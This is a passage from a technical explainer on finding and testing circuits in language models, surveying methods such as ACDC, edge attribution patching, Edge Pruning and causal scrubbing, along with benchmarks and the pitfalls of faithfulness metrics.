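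A low threshold doesn't guarantee a close match, either. Each removal may add almost τ to the divergence, so 1,000 removals could add almost 1,000τ. But the main practical problem is speed, because ACDC has to run the model again for every edge it tests, and GPT-2 small requires more than 32,000 tests.

### EAP: estimating every effect at once

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, introduced, avoids these repeated runs by estimating what patching would do:

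estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

The gradient, calculated on the clean run, gives the rate at which the performance measure changes with each number in the activation. Suppose an edge carries (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0, 2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.5, −0.3). The difference is (−2, 1), so the estimated effect is −2 × 0.5 + 1 × (−0.3) = −1.3.

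One backward pass, the same calculation used in training, computes the gradients for every edge, so EAP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for each pair of prompts, however many edges the model has. Researchers average the scores over many pairs and keep the edges with the largest absolute values.

The estimate is exact if the performance measure changes linearly as the activation moves from its clean value to its corrupted one. Syed and colleagues tested the estimates on a small model that completes Python documentation and found that they explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects. Even so, EAP recovered circuits that people had found better than ACDC did on two of their three tasks. Running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept improved the results further.

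EAP fails if the performance measure is the KL divergence from the clean run. With nothing patched, that divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero and every edge gets a score of zero.

Mueller and colleagues point out that gradient methods such as edge attribution patching (EAP) are not strictly causal, because they don't intervene on the edges they score. An EAP score predicts the effect of patching an edge, and patching the edge would check that prediction.

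### EAP-IG: averaging the gradient

A similar failure can affect a single edge when the performance measure has levelled off. Suppose one activation a determines the measure m by

m(a) = 1 − e^(−a)

and a is 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching it reduces m from 0.95 to 0, so the true effect is −0.95. But the curve is almost flat at a = 3, where the gradient is e^(−3), or about 0.05. EAP gives (0 − 3) × 0.05 = −0.15, less than a sixth of the true effect.

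EAP can also overestimate an effect. If a were 0 on the clean prompt and 3 on the corrupted one, the gradient would be 1 and EAP would give +3, while the true effect would be only +0.95. Syed and colleagues saw such overestimates in their data.

Averaging the gradient over the whole path from 0 to 3 solves the problem:

| Gradient used, with clean a = 3 | Value | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| At the clean value (EAP) | 0.050 | −0.15 |
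| Average over the whole path | 0.317 | −0.95 |
| Average at a = 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3 | 0.231 | −0.69 |
| Average of the two ends | 0.525 | −1.57 |

This technique is called integrated gradients, and Hanna and colleagues combined it with EAP to make EAP-IG. They used five steps, so EAP-IG takes about five times as long as EAP.

EAP-IG mixes the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts in different proportions and runs the model on each mixture. An activation deep inside the model may therefore follow a curved path instead of the straight line in the example. If a were 3t² when the input was a fraction t of the way from corrupted to clean, the averaged gradient would give −1.51 instead of −0.95. Another method moves the activations themselves, but it must work through the model one group of parts at a time. Hanna and colleagues found that it performed about as well as EAP-IG and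 was slower.

Accurate estimates don't seem to be the main reason that EAP-IG works. Its errors were not consistently smaller than EAP's, though its scores correlated better with the true effects. Averaging the gradients at only the two ends did about as well on five of the six tasks. Choosing a circuit only requires scores that rank the important edges near the top.

EAP sometimes fails even at that. On a task that requires matching a verb to its subject, it gave too low a score to the essential edge from the input to the first MLP. Many of the edges it did choose came from heads that had no inputs in the circuit. After Hanna and colleagues removed such heads and their edges, nothing was left of EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges. One way to reduce this problem is to build the circuit backwards from the output, at each step adding the highest-scoring edge that leads into a node already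 in the circuit.

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) describes the current standard workflow, in which researchers average edge scores over a dataset and keep the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the behaviour. The paper notes that this assumes the model handles every example in the same way.

Someone investigating a particular answer may want a circuit for just one prompt. In *Query Circuits*, Wu and Barez (2026) found that this is harder than finding a circuit for many prompts, partly because averaging over prompts dilutes edges that score highly only by accident. They also found that a search on a paraphrase could succeed when a search on the original prompt failed, so they sampled several candidates and kept the best. This way, 1.3% of the edges in Llama-3.2-1B recovered on average about 60% of the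 model's performance on a multiple-choice question. But 1.3% is still around 5,000 edges, far more than anyone could easily interpret.

### Learning which edges to keep

ACDC considers edges one after another, and EAP scores each edge as if it were the only one to change. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) chooses all the edges together. It uses the formula for patching many edges, but lets each k take any value between 0 and 1. At k = 0.7, for example, the later node receives 70% of the clean contribution and 30% of the corrupted one. Because k can change gradually, gradient descent can adjust all the values to match the full model's output while keeping few edges. The model's weights stay fixed, and at the end each k becomes 0 or 1.

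This method, Edge Pruning, found circuits in GPT-2 small with less than half the edges that earlier methods needed for a similar match on the more varied IOI sentences. In CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, it found circuits of about 1,500 edges (less than 0.04% of the total) for evaluating logical expressions. Its main drawback is that it needs more memory. Each node receives its own mixture of earlier outputs instead of sharing a single residual stream, so the computer has to store all those outputs separately.

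Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, reduced memory use to between a third and an eleventh by masking nodes instead of edges. Their nodes range from a layer's entire attention block or MLP down to single neurons. On IOI, they removed half the MLPs and 73.6% of the MLPs' first set of neurons, with 95.8% accuracy. Edge Pruning had kept every MLP whole. However, node masks do not identify the individual connections between the remaining parts.

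Learned masks can also overfit, as Mueller and colleagues warn, by selecting edges that happen to work on the training examples. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore tested their circuits on separate examples, which they say earlier work had not done.

### Sheaves: circuits that work alone

All the methods described so far can replace everything outside a circuit with activations from other prompts. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) object that these activations still contain information that helps with the task. When they instead set everything outside circuits from earlier work to zero, performance often fell to near chance.

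The DiscoGP method learns masks for edges and for individual weights, and replaces whatever it removes with zero. It minimises a combination of three losses. The faithfulness loss is low when the part it keeps gives the same answer as the full model. The completeness loss is low when the rest of the model assigns equal probability to all the candidate answers. The sparsity loss is low when the kept part is small.

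Later work calls the result a *sheaf*. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) defines a sheaf as a subgraph that contributes causally to the behaviour and can sustain it alone. Chen and colleagues found pairs of sheaves for IOI with very few edges in common.

A good argument against replacing a head's output with zeros is that later parts of the model may rely on its average output as a constant, so removing it can break the model even when the head does nothing specific to the task. Wang and colleagues avoided zeros for this reason, after finding that they gave noisy results. Yu and colleagues reply that the noise reflects weaknesses in the circuits. Both could be true, because when a circuit fails under zero ablation, we can't tell from the failure whether it lacked something specific to the task or just a constant that the corrupted prompt would have supplied.

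### Comparing the methods

| Method | Computing cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Path patching by hand | Repeated runs for every head at each step, plus the researchers' time | Heads with tested or proposed roles |
| ACDC | At least one run per edge tested | A subgraph that depends on the threshold and sometimes the order |
| EAP | Two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts | An estimated effect for every edge |
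| EAP-IG | About five times as much as EAP | An estimated effect for every edge, usually with a better choice of top edges |
| Edge Pruning | A training run with high memory use | A set of edges chosen together |
| DiscoGP | A training run | A set of edges, and optionally weights, that can do the task alone |

Only path patching by hand comes with an explanation of what the circuit's parts do, because Wang and colleagues ran separate experiments to find out. The automated methods return a list of edges, so someone still has to work out the algorithm. In the refusal example, these methods can support the claim that the model uses certain connections when it refuses, but not yet that it reaches the refusal by a stated algorithm.

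### A circuit the model uses, or one that can do the task?

When a mask is learned, the optimiser searches for a subgraph that gives the right output, but the whole model may produce that output differently.

Suppose a network computes h1 + h2 + h3, where h1 and h2 equal the input x and h3 equals −x. When x = 3, the output is 3. Setting h1 or h2 to zero reduces it to 0, and setting h3 to zero raises it to 6. All three units affect the answer, so ACDC with a small threshold would keep them all. But h1 alone matches the network's output on every input, so a mask trained for accuracy and small size would keep only h1 or only h2, omitting two units that affect the answer. Either circuit would also pass a completeness test like DiscoGP's, because the remaining units sum to 0 and so fail to reproduce the output.

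Haider and colleagues argue that replacing activations with zeros or averages makes this problem worse, because pruning may then "learn a new solution". They compare this to research showing that networks with random weights can contain subnetworks that perform a task nobody trained them to do. Conmy and colleagues found some evidence of this when they ran several methods on a reset network that lacked the trained model's ability. With zeros, an older mask-learning method and one that ranks heads by importance both made some progress on the task, which suggests that these two methods are somewhat more likely to find circuits that don't exist. The mask-learning method still made some progress with corrupted activations, so changing the replacement does not fully solve the problem.

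In Haider and colleagues' own comparison on IOI, DiscoGP's circuit chose the correct name 93.1% of the time, about as often as Edge Pruning's at 95.2%. But its logit difference was 8.75, while Edge Pruning's was 3.62. Wang and Hanna measured 3.6 to 3.8 for the full model on similar prompts. So DiscoGP's circuit could do the task, but it didn't behave much like GPT-2. This is partly by design, as Yu and colleagues care about accuracy on the task and consider it unfair to penalise a circuit for changes to unrelated predictions. But the larger logit difference reflects a stronger preference for the correct name, which isn't an unrelated prediction.

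A circuit can also match the full model's output closely and still misrepresent the computation, as the three-unit network shows and Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge. It helps to examine the selected parts while the whole model runs normally. Wang and colleagues did this when they measured where the name movers attended, and researchers who used ACDC to study how GPT-2 small predicts pronouns checked the main pathway the same way.

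## How is a circuit tested?

Circuit discovery produces a list of edges. Researchers then test how well those edges account for the model's behaviour, usually by ablating part of the model and comparing its performance with that of the intact model.

### Faithfulness

The standard test leaves the circuit running normally and ablates everything else. If m is a performance measure such as the average logit difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

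f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

where m(full) is the intact model's score and m(empty) is its score with every edge ablated. If the full model scores 3.0, the empty one −1.0 and the circuit 2.6, then f = 3.6/4.0 = 0.90. The circuit recovers 90% of what the model loses when everything is ablated.

The value of f can fall below 0 or rise above 1. A circuit can outperform the whole model if it leaves out parts that lower the correct answer's score, such as the negative name movers. A score of 3.8 would give f = 1.2. A score of −1.8, which is worse than the empty model's, would give f = −0.2.

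The formula is also erratic when the full and empty scores are close together, or in the wrong order. Wu and Barez found examples among circuits for single multiple-choice questions. On one question, the model scored 0.17 normally and 0.39 on the corrupted version, which made the denominator negative. The circuit scored 0.09, worse than either, and received a faithfulness of 1.32. Wu and Barez proposed a bounded alternative, which is equivalent to

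NDF = 1 − min(|1 − f|, 1)

This penalises a circuit equally for overshooting and undershooting the model. It gives 0.90 when f is 0.90, 0.80 when f is 1.2, and 0 when f is 2 or more.

Both measures can hide mistakes when researchers average performance over prompts that the model mostly gets right. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) checked whether circuits also reproduce the model's wrong answers. The original IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0.956 when everything outside it was replaced with average activations. It chose the same name as GPT-2 small on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those the model got wrong. Three circuits found by automated methods reproduced between 11% and 42% of the errors, even though those methods aimed to match the model's outputs rather than the correct answers.

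The model's errors tend to have narrow margins, so a small disturbance could easily reverse them. But on IOI the gap remained when Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers given by similar margins. They then made 63 additions to the circuit, restoring some of the missing heads at particular positions. On new prompts, this raised the share of errors reproduced from 14% to 75% and lowered agreement on correct answers by only 0.4 percentage points. The original circuit had evidently left out heads that help produce the errors.

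### Completeness and minimality

Faithfulness cannot detect a missing backup. In the network that outputs the larger of two equal units, a circuit containing only h1 has perfect faithfulness, although the model also uses h2. Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. They remove the same set of parts K from both the circuit and the full model, and calculate

incompleteness = |m(circuit without K) − m(full model without K)|

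A complete circuit should have a low score for every K. If K is h1 and x = 3, the circuit's output falls to 0 but the full model still outputs 3, which shows that the circuit is missing a unit.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets K, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole groups such as the name movers, and found low scores. Then they searched for bad cases by adding one part to K at a time. The circuit, the best known in the field, failed this hardest version of its completeness test, with scores as high as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. The sets found this way mixed heads from several groups, and Wang and colleagues could not usually interpret them.

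They also tested a simpler circuit without the backup and negative name movers. Its average logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the larger circuit's, which was off by 0.46. But removing random sets or whole groups of heads showed that the simpler circuit was incomplete, so relying on faithfulness alone would have led them to prefer the worse explanation.

Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contains nothing unnecessary. A part with a backup can look unnecessary if it is removed alone, so Wang and colleagues asked whether removing each part matters once some set K of other parts is gone. For h1, K consists of h2. Every head in the IOI circuit passed, but the test was lenient, because the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head and some heads changed the logit difference by only about 1% of its original value.

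### Removing the circuit

A more direct test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model running. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, put this on the same scale as faithfulness:

remaining behaviour = (m(model without circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full) − m(empty))

The ideal result is 0. If the model in the first example scored −0.2 without the circuit, the result would be 0.8/4.0 = 0.20, so a fifth of the behaviour would remain. Arora and colleagues call this measure completeness too, but it covers only the case in Wang's definition where K is the whole circuit.

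A large drop in performance may only mean that the circuit contains something the model needs for every task. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) therefore remove the same circuit while the model does other tasks, and subtract the average damage on those tasks from the damage on the target task. Suppose removal destroys 80% of performance on the target task, 50% on a second task and 10% on a third, and slightly improves a fourth. They count the improvement as zero damage, so the average across the other three tasks is 20% and the net score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

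Backup heads can distort removal tests too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured an effect of 0.14 for GPT-2's name movers, compared with 0.74 for their backups. They then averaged over many runs, removing different sets of heads in each. In these runs they also held some later heads at their normal values so that those heads could not compensate. The name movers' effect rose to 1.16 and the backups' fell to 0.60, which fits the roles that Wang and colleagues had assigned them.

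### Causal scrubbing

The tests described so far check which parts belong in the circuit, and a circuit could pass them all even if the researcher's explanation of it were wrong. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the explanation. If the explanation implies that two inputs should produce equivalent activations at some location, swapping those activations shouldn't change the model's behaviour.

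One hypothesis about the network that adds three numbers is that a single location stores x + y. To test it, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3) and replaces the activation at that location with the one from (0, 3, 8). Because 0 + 3 equals 1 + 2, the output stays at 6 if the hypothesis is right. If the location holds only x, and y reaches the output by another route, the output becomes 0 + 2 + 3 = 5.

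In a full causal scrub, researchers make such swaps throughout the model at once, choosing at random among inputs that are equivalent under the hypothesis. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can receive activations from any input. The more of the model's behaviour is preserved, the better the hypothesis scores.

Wang and colleagues did a smaller experiment of this kind. They believed that the heads that detect the repeated "John" pass on its position rather than the name itself. They replaced those heads' outputs with ones from sentences that repeated a different name in the same position. This changed the logit difference by less than 8% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Using outputs from sentences with the position altered produced at least 88% of that drop.

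Causal scrubbing is better at catching hypotheses that leave out something important than ones that include too much. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters in every part of the network allows no swaps between different inputs, so the network's behaviour doesn't change and the test provides no evidence. Unchanged behaviour is strong evidence only if the hypothesis allowed many swaps.

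### Statistical tests of six circuits

None of these scores comes with an obvious pass mark. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, addressed this by turning the criteria into statistical tests. The three strictest each start from a null hypothesis that describes an ideal circuit:

- **Equivalence:** on a random example, the circuit has a 40–60% chance of scoring higher than the full model.
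- **Independence:** with the circuit ablated, the model's score on an example is statistically independent of its normal score.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit matters more than at least 90% of removals of irrelevant edges. To obtain irrelevant edges for comparison, they added random paths to the circuit.

A circuit passes a test if the null hypothesis is not rejected. The tests covered six circuits from earlier research, two of which came from networks built to run a known program.

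| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction (continue A B … A with B), two-layer model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, four-layer model | Fail | Fail | Conflicting results |
| IOI, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later year ("from 1517 to 15"), GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The documentation circuit is listed as passing the minimality test in the main results, but according to the appendix, fewer than half of its edges differed significantly from irrelevant ones.

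The failures vary in seriousness. A circuit that did even slightly worse than the model on every example would fail the equivalence test. The minimality test removes one edge at a time, so it may reject backups that would pass Wang's version. But when Shi and colleagues removed many edges together, they could drop about half the edges of the later-year circuit and a fifth of those in the IOI circuit with little loss of faithfulness. The independence failures mean the rest of the model still contains some information relevant to the task. Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it may appear, because Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often those tests miss a real flaw.

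Two easier tests compare circuits with random sets of edges. The IOI and later-year circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges, so their faithfulness was not due to chance. Ablating any of the four discovered circuits also did more damage than ablating an equal number of random edges outside it.

Ablating the IOI or later-year circuit with corrupted activations did more damage than ablating the entire model the same way. The size of the damage is therefore a poor guide to how much of the mechanism someone has found. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cap the damage to the target task at 100% in their net score so that damage beyond that doesn't raise a circuit's score.

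### Networks with known circuits

The two circuits that passed every test came from Tracr, which compiles programs written in a simple language called RASP into the weights of a transformer. One program reverses a short sequence, and the other calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x". Because the compiler determines what each part of the transformer does, researchers can compare a proposed circuit with the correct one.

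But compiled weights look very different from learned ones. InterpBench, a later collection of test networks, uses trained networks instead. Each is trained to behave like a chosen algorithm when researchers swap activations between inputs, and to keep parts outside the intended circuit from affecting the output. The resulting weights are more natural, but the tasks are still simple and people still design the circuits.

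### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a common benchmark for methods that had mostly been tested on one or two tasks. Its tasks are IOI, two-digit arithmetic, easy multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Part of the test data is private, and the IOI sentences in that part contain names that do not appear in the public data.

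MIB has two tracks. In the circuit track, each method supplies circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges. The benchmark plots faithfulness against size and calculates two scores:

- CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) = the area under the curve f
- CMD (integrated circuit–model distance) = the area between f and 1

If f were 0.9 at every circuit size, CPR would be 0.9 and CMD 0.1. If f were 1.5 at every size, CPR would rise to 1.5, but CMD would worsen to 0.5. A higher CPR therefore means that the circuits do the task better, while a lower CMD means that they match the model more closely.

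Mueller and colleagues also followed InterpBench in training a network with a known IOI circuit. They then measured how well each method ranked the circuit's edges above the network's other edges.

| Method | CMD: IOI, GPT-2 | CMD: IOI, Qwen | CMD: harder ARC questions, Llama | AUROC: known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | not run | 0.28 |
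| EAP | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, mixing inputs | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, mixing activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

EAP-IG with mixed inputs did best on average across CMD and CPR. Patching every edge, which measures the exact effects that EAP only estimates, did worse than guessing on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because patching was so slow that they used fewer examples, and because even exact effects of single edges may not predict what happens when many change together. A good CMD also does not guarantee the right edges, since the method with the best average missed a good deal of the true ranking on the known circuit.

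The second track tests whether a method can find a particular variable in a model's activations. For example, a model adding 17 and 25 might store whether to carry a one. The method gives a location for this variable, and the benchmark replaces the value there with the value from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the location is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

The best method was distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns directions in the activations by training on swaps like this one. SAE features generally worked no better than the ordinary dimensions of the activations. In Gemma, for instance, swapping the variable for the position of the right answer to an easy ARC question gave the predicted output 76% of the time with DAS, 63% with ordinary dimensions and 54% with SAE features, averaged over layers. No method reliably found a carry variable, with Gemma's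 results at chance and Llama's only somewhat better, so the arithmetic hypothesis itself may be wrong.

### Newer results

A 2025 competition brought eight new methods to the circuit track. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), the best CPR scores generally came from combining several methods' edge scores, and many of the best CMD scores came from discarding edges that helped on some samples of the data and hurt on others. No method won overall. In the variable track, adding nonlinear functions to DAS raised accuracy on the variable for a city's continent in Llama from 75% to about 84%. Arad and colleagues warn that a sufficiently flexible method can find variables the model doesn't contain, the same problem Hewitt and Liang found with large probes.

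By September 2026, a new method led the circuit leaderboard by a wide margin. *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a single ranking of edges by training on circuits of many sizes. But a CPR of 5.6 means that faithfulness, averaged over circuit sizes, was far above 1, so the circuits' outputs favored the correct answer much more strongly than the full models' outputs do.

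Arora, Acharya and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and a second one that also affects CMD. Because the area uses a linear scale, circuits with more than half of the model's edges determine half the score, while those with under 1% determine only a hundredth. Yet the small circuits are the ones people might be able to understand. The researchers propose an additional score that measures accuracy instead of logit difference and gives small circuits more weight. In October, Vaidyanathan and colleagues reported that their method beat the published Matryoshka circuits on CMD, on the damage caused by removing the circuit, and on damage specific to the task.

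### What these tests add to a probe's accuracy

A probe can score perfectly on held-out examples by reading a unit that the model ignores, such as h2 in the first two-unit network. Faithfulness distinguishes the two units, because a circuit containing only h2 scores 0 and one containing only h1 scores 1. Removal tests add evidence that the model depends on the circuit, and causal scrubbing can support a claim about which algorithm the model uses. Completeness tests come closest to checking that nothing else produces the behaviour, but researchers can search only a small fraction of the possible sets of components.

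Researchers can count a probe's errors by comparing its outputs with labels. They can't count a proposed circuit's errors this way unless they already know the correct circuit, as they do for networks that Tracr compiles from human-written programs.

Not all the benefits come from tracing circuits. DAS, the leading method in MIB's original variable track, works on activations and traces no connections, yet it passes a causal test that a probe's accuracy can't replace. Circuit tests also check which connections the model needs, but the result depends on what researchers substitute for the connections they remove.

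## When do high test scores mislead?

A circuit's faithfulness score depends on what researchers put in place of the parts they remove, and on the prompts they use. Either choice can produce a high score for a circuit that misdescribes the model. Patching can also create an effect that the model doesn't normally have. Probes share some of these weaknesses.

### The choice of replacement

Suppose a model's preference for "Mary" over "John" is the product of two internal values:

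preference = h1 · h2

Here h1 measures how strongly the context favours "Mary", and h2 is 1 if the sentence calls for a name and 0 otherwise. On a clean IOI prompt, h1 = 3 and h2 = 1. On a corrupted prompt with three unrelated names, h1 = 0, but h2 is still 1. A proposed circuit contains only h1.

| Replacement for removed parts | Full model | Everything removed | Circuit | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
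| Values from the corrupted prompt | 3 · 1 = 3 | 0 · 1 = 0 | 3 · 1 = 3 | 1 |
| Zeros | 3 · 1 = 3 | 0 · 0 = 0 | 3 · 0 = 0 | 0 |

Both scores are correct. The circuit explains how the model chooses between the two names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next. Using mean values would give the same result as the first row, because h2 is 1 on every corrupted prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, studied the Tracr network that calculates the proportion of tokens that are "x". One of its edges carries only the tokens' positions. Replacing those values with zeros disrupts the calculation, but replacing them with values from another input, known as resampling, has no effect because the positions are the same for every input. Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit but searched for the circuit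 with resampling, so their three methods seemed to make mistakes. Miller and colleagues ran edge-based versions of those methods, and all three perfectly recovered the circuit that is correct under resampling.

They also retested the original IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had replaced the output of whole heads with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit uses them, and found that the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit fixed and varied the test:

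| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Replace edges instead of whole heads | Higher, with a median well over 100% |
| Resample instead of using averages | Lower, though clearly so only for whole heads |
| Ignore the circuit's token positions | Lower |
| Calculate the averages from more prompts | Higher |
| Average the percentages for each prompt, instead of dividing one average by the other | Higher |

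The first result is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of edges, so replacing edges is the closer test of their hypothesis. The scores also varied widely between prompts, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore come from large overshoots and undershoots that cancel.

Miller and colleagues reviewed seven earlier studies, each of which had used a different combination of such choices, so the studies' scores are hard to compare. They advise matching the test to the claim. Someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that decides a name comes next should replace activations with zeros, and someone who takes that mechanism for granted should replace them with averages.

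This would matter less if every replacement ranked circuits in the same order. To check this, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, made many circuits of equal size by swapping parts of known circuits for parts outside them. For each pair, they compared which circuit was more faithful by KL divergence and which more often gave the model's answer on new prompts (or, on the later-year task, a valid year). The table shows how often the more faithful circuit did worse on the new prompts.

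| Task | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Later year | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Python documentation | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The comparison favours resampling, because Geng and colleagues also used resampling when they counted the circuits' answers. The last two columns therefore partly reflect disagreement between replacement methods, and they don't show that zeros or averages are worse. The disagreement in the first column is harder to dismiss. Some is expected, since a small change in the probabilities can reverse a close answer, but the rate was higher, between 13% and 24%, for circuits that ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a mask-learning method had found. Geng and colleagues then picked 100 persistent cases and restored some of the model's normal activations. This reversed the wrong preference in 96, which suggests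 the replacements had helped cause it.

Measuring a probe's accuracy doesn't involve replacing any activations, so the score can't depend on the choice of replacement. Wrong answers on different prompts also can't cancel each other out. But the choice of replacement matters whenever researchers intervene on activations, whether or not they trace connections. When Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from BERT's activations, they in effect set some directions to zero, and they could have used averages instead.

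### Two mechanisms in one circuit

Circuit discovery usually averages edge scores over a dataset, and Rai and colleagues tested what happens when the dataset mixes two tasks. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct addition problems such as "10 + 50 =" and questions that test entity binding, the ability to keep track of what goes with what. For example, a prompt might describe a key in one box and a rose in another, and the model would have to name the object in one of the boxes. They then used EAP-IG to find circuits containing 5% of the model's edges.

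| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for each task fails on the other, so the model evidently handles the two tasks differently. But the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks does at least as well on each task as that task's own circuit. Someone who saw only the mixture circuit's scores, in the last row, could conclude that the model has a single mechanism for both.

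Judging by its edges, the mixed circuit seems to be mostly a combination of the addition and entity-binding circuits. Of those edges, 15% appeared only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Measuring faithfulness does not reveal this, because adding the edges for one task need not harm performance on the other. Testing for minimality wouldn't reveal it either, since removing an edge that only addition uses would still lower the average score on the mixture of tasks.

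Prompts for what people consider a single task may involve different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks. For example, some IOI sentences had three people instead of two, and some entity-binding questions asked about the eighth object in a list instead of the first. They then compared 136 pairs of variants across three models, testing each variant's circuit on the other's prompts. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

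The 86 pairs in which only one circuit transferred are weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than they seem. A circuit for adding three numbers may contain everything needed to add two, in which case it will transfer to the simpler task, but the circuit for adding two won't transfer to the harder one. The seven pairs in which neither circuit transferred are the best evidence, and they all came from IOI or entity binding. For the simplest task, continuing a repeated sequence, every circuit transferred.

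Rai and colleagues' remedy, data-driven circuit discovery, is to group the prompts before looking for circuits:

1. Score every edge on each prompt separately.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress each prompt's marks into 20 numbers, and use a standard clustering algorithm to group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Find a circuit for each group in the usual way.

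On a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence prompts in GPT-2 small, the method produced seven groups, none of which contained prompts from both tasks. It also separated the variants in the seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred. But the resulting circuits clearly specialised in different variants in only four of those pairs, and random groups of prompts also produced some specialisation in two. For the other 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping, even though the researchers had set the number of groups. Clear groups can therefore suggest that a dataset contains several mechanisms, but their absence is not good evidence that there is only one.

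Probes have the same weakness, because it comes from the dataset. Suppose h1 signals a property in half the examples and h2 signals it in the other half, each taking the value 1 when it signals the property and 0 otherwise. A probe with the score h1 + h2 − 0.5 would classify every example correctly, and might make it look as if the model has one representation of the property. A probe trained on only one half would fail on the other. Mistaking two representations for one matters less for an alarm, which can combine any number of signals, than for a circuit meant to explain how the model works.

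### Sampling noise

Even if every prompt uses the same mechanism, a different sample of prompts may lead to a different circuit. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this for EAP-IG in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. For each task, they made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one. They put each prompt back after drawing it, so some prompts appeared several times in a new dataset and, on average, about 37% did not appear at all. They found a circuit from each dataset and compared the circuits in pairs using the Jaccard index:

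J = number of edges in both circuits / number of edges in either circuit

If two circuits have 100 edges each and share 72 of them, then J = 72/128, or about 0.56, which is close to the experiment's average of 0.561. When Méloux and colleagues paraphrased the prompts instead, the average was 0.799, equivalent to sharing 89 of 100 edges. Rewording the prompts therefore seems to change the circuit less than resampling them does. The comparison is not exact, because they didn't paraphrase the prompts for one of the three tasks.

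To find where the variation comes from, researchers patched the edges of GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its mean. For the quicker estimates from EAP, it was often larger than the mean. Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. If the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean, which is accurate enough to identify the edges that matter most. But edges close to the cutoff may have nearly equal scores, so a small change can move them in or out of the circuit.

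Misleading scores account for only part of the low average for resampling. The circuits from the resampled datasets gave a different answer from the full model on 44% of prompts, so many of them would have failed a faithfulness test.

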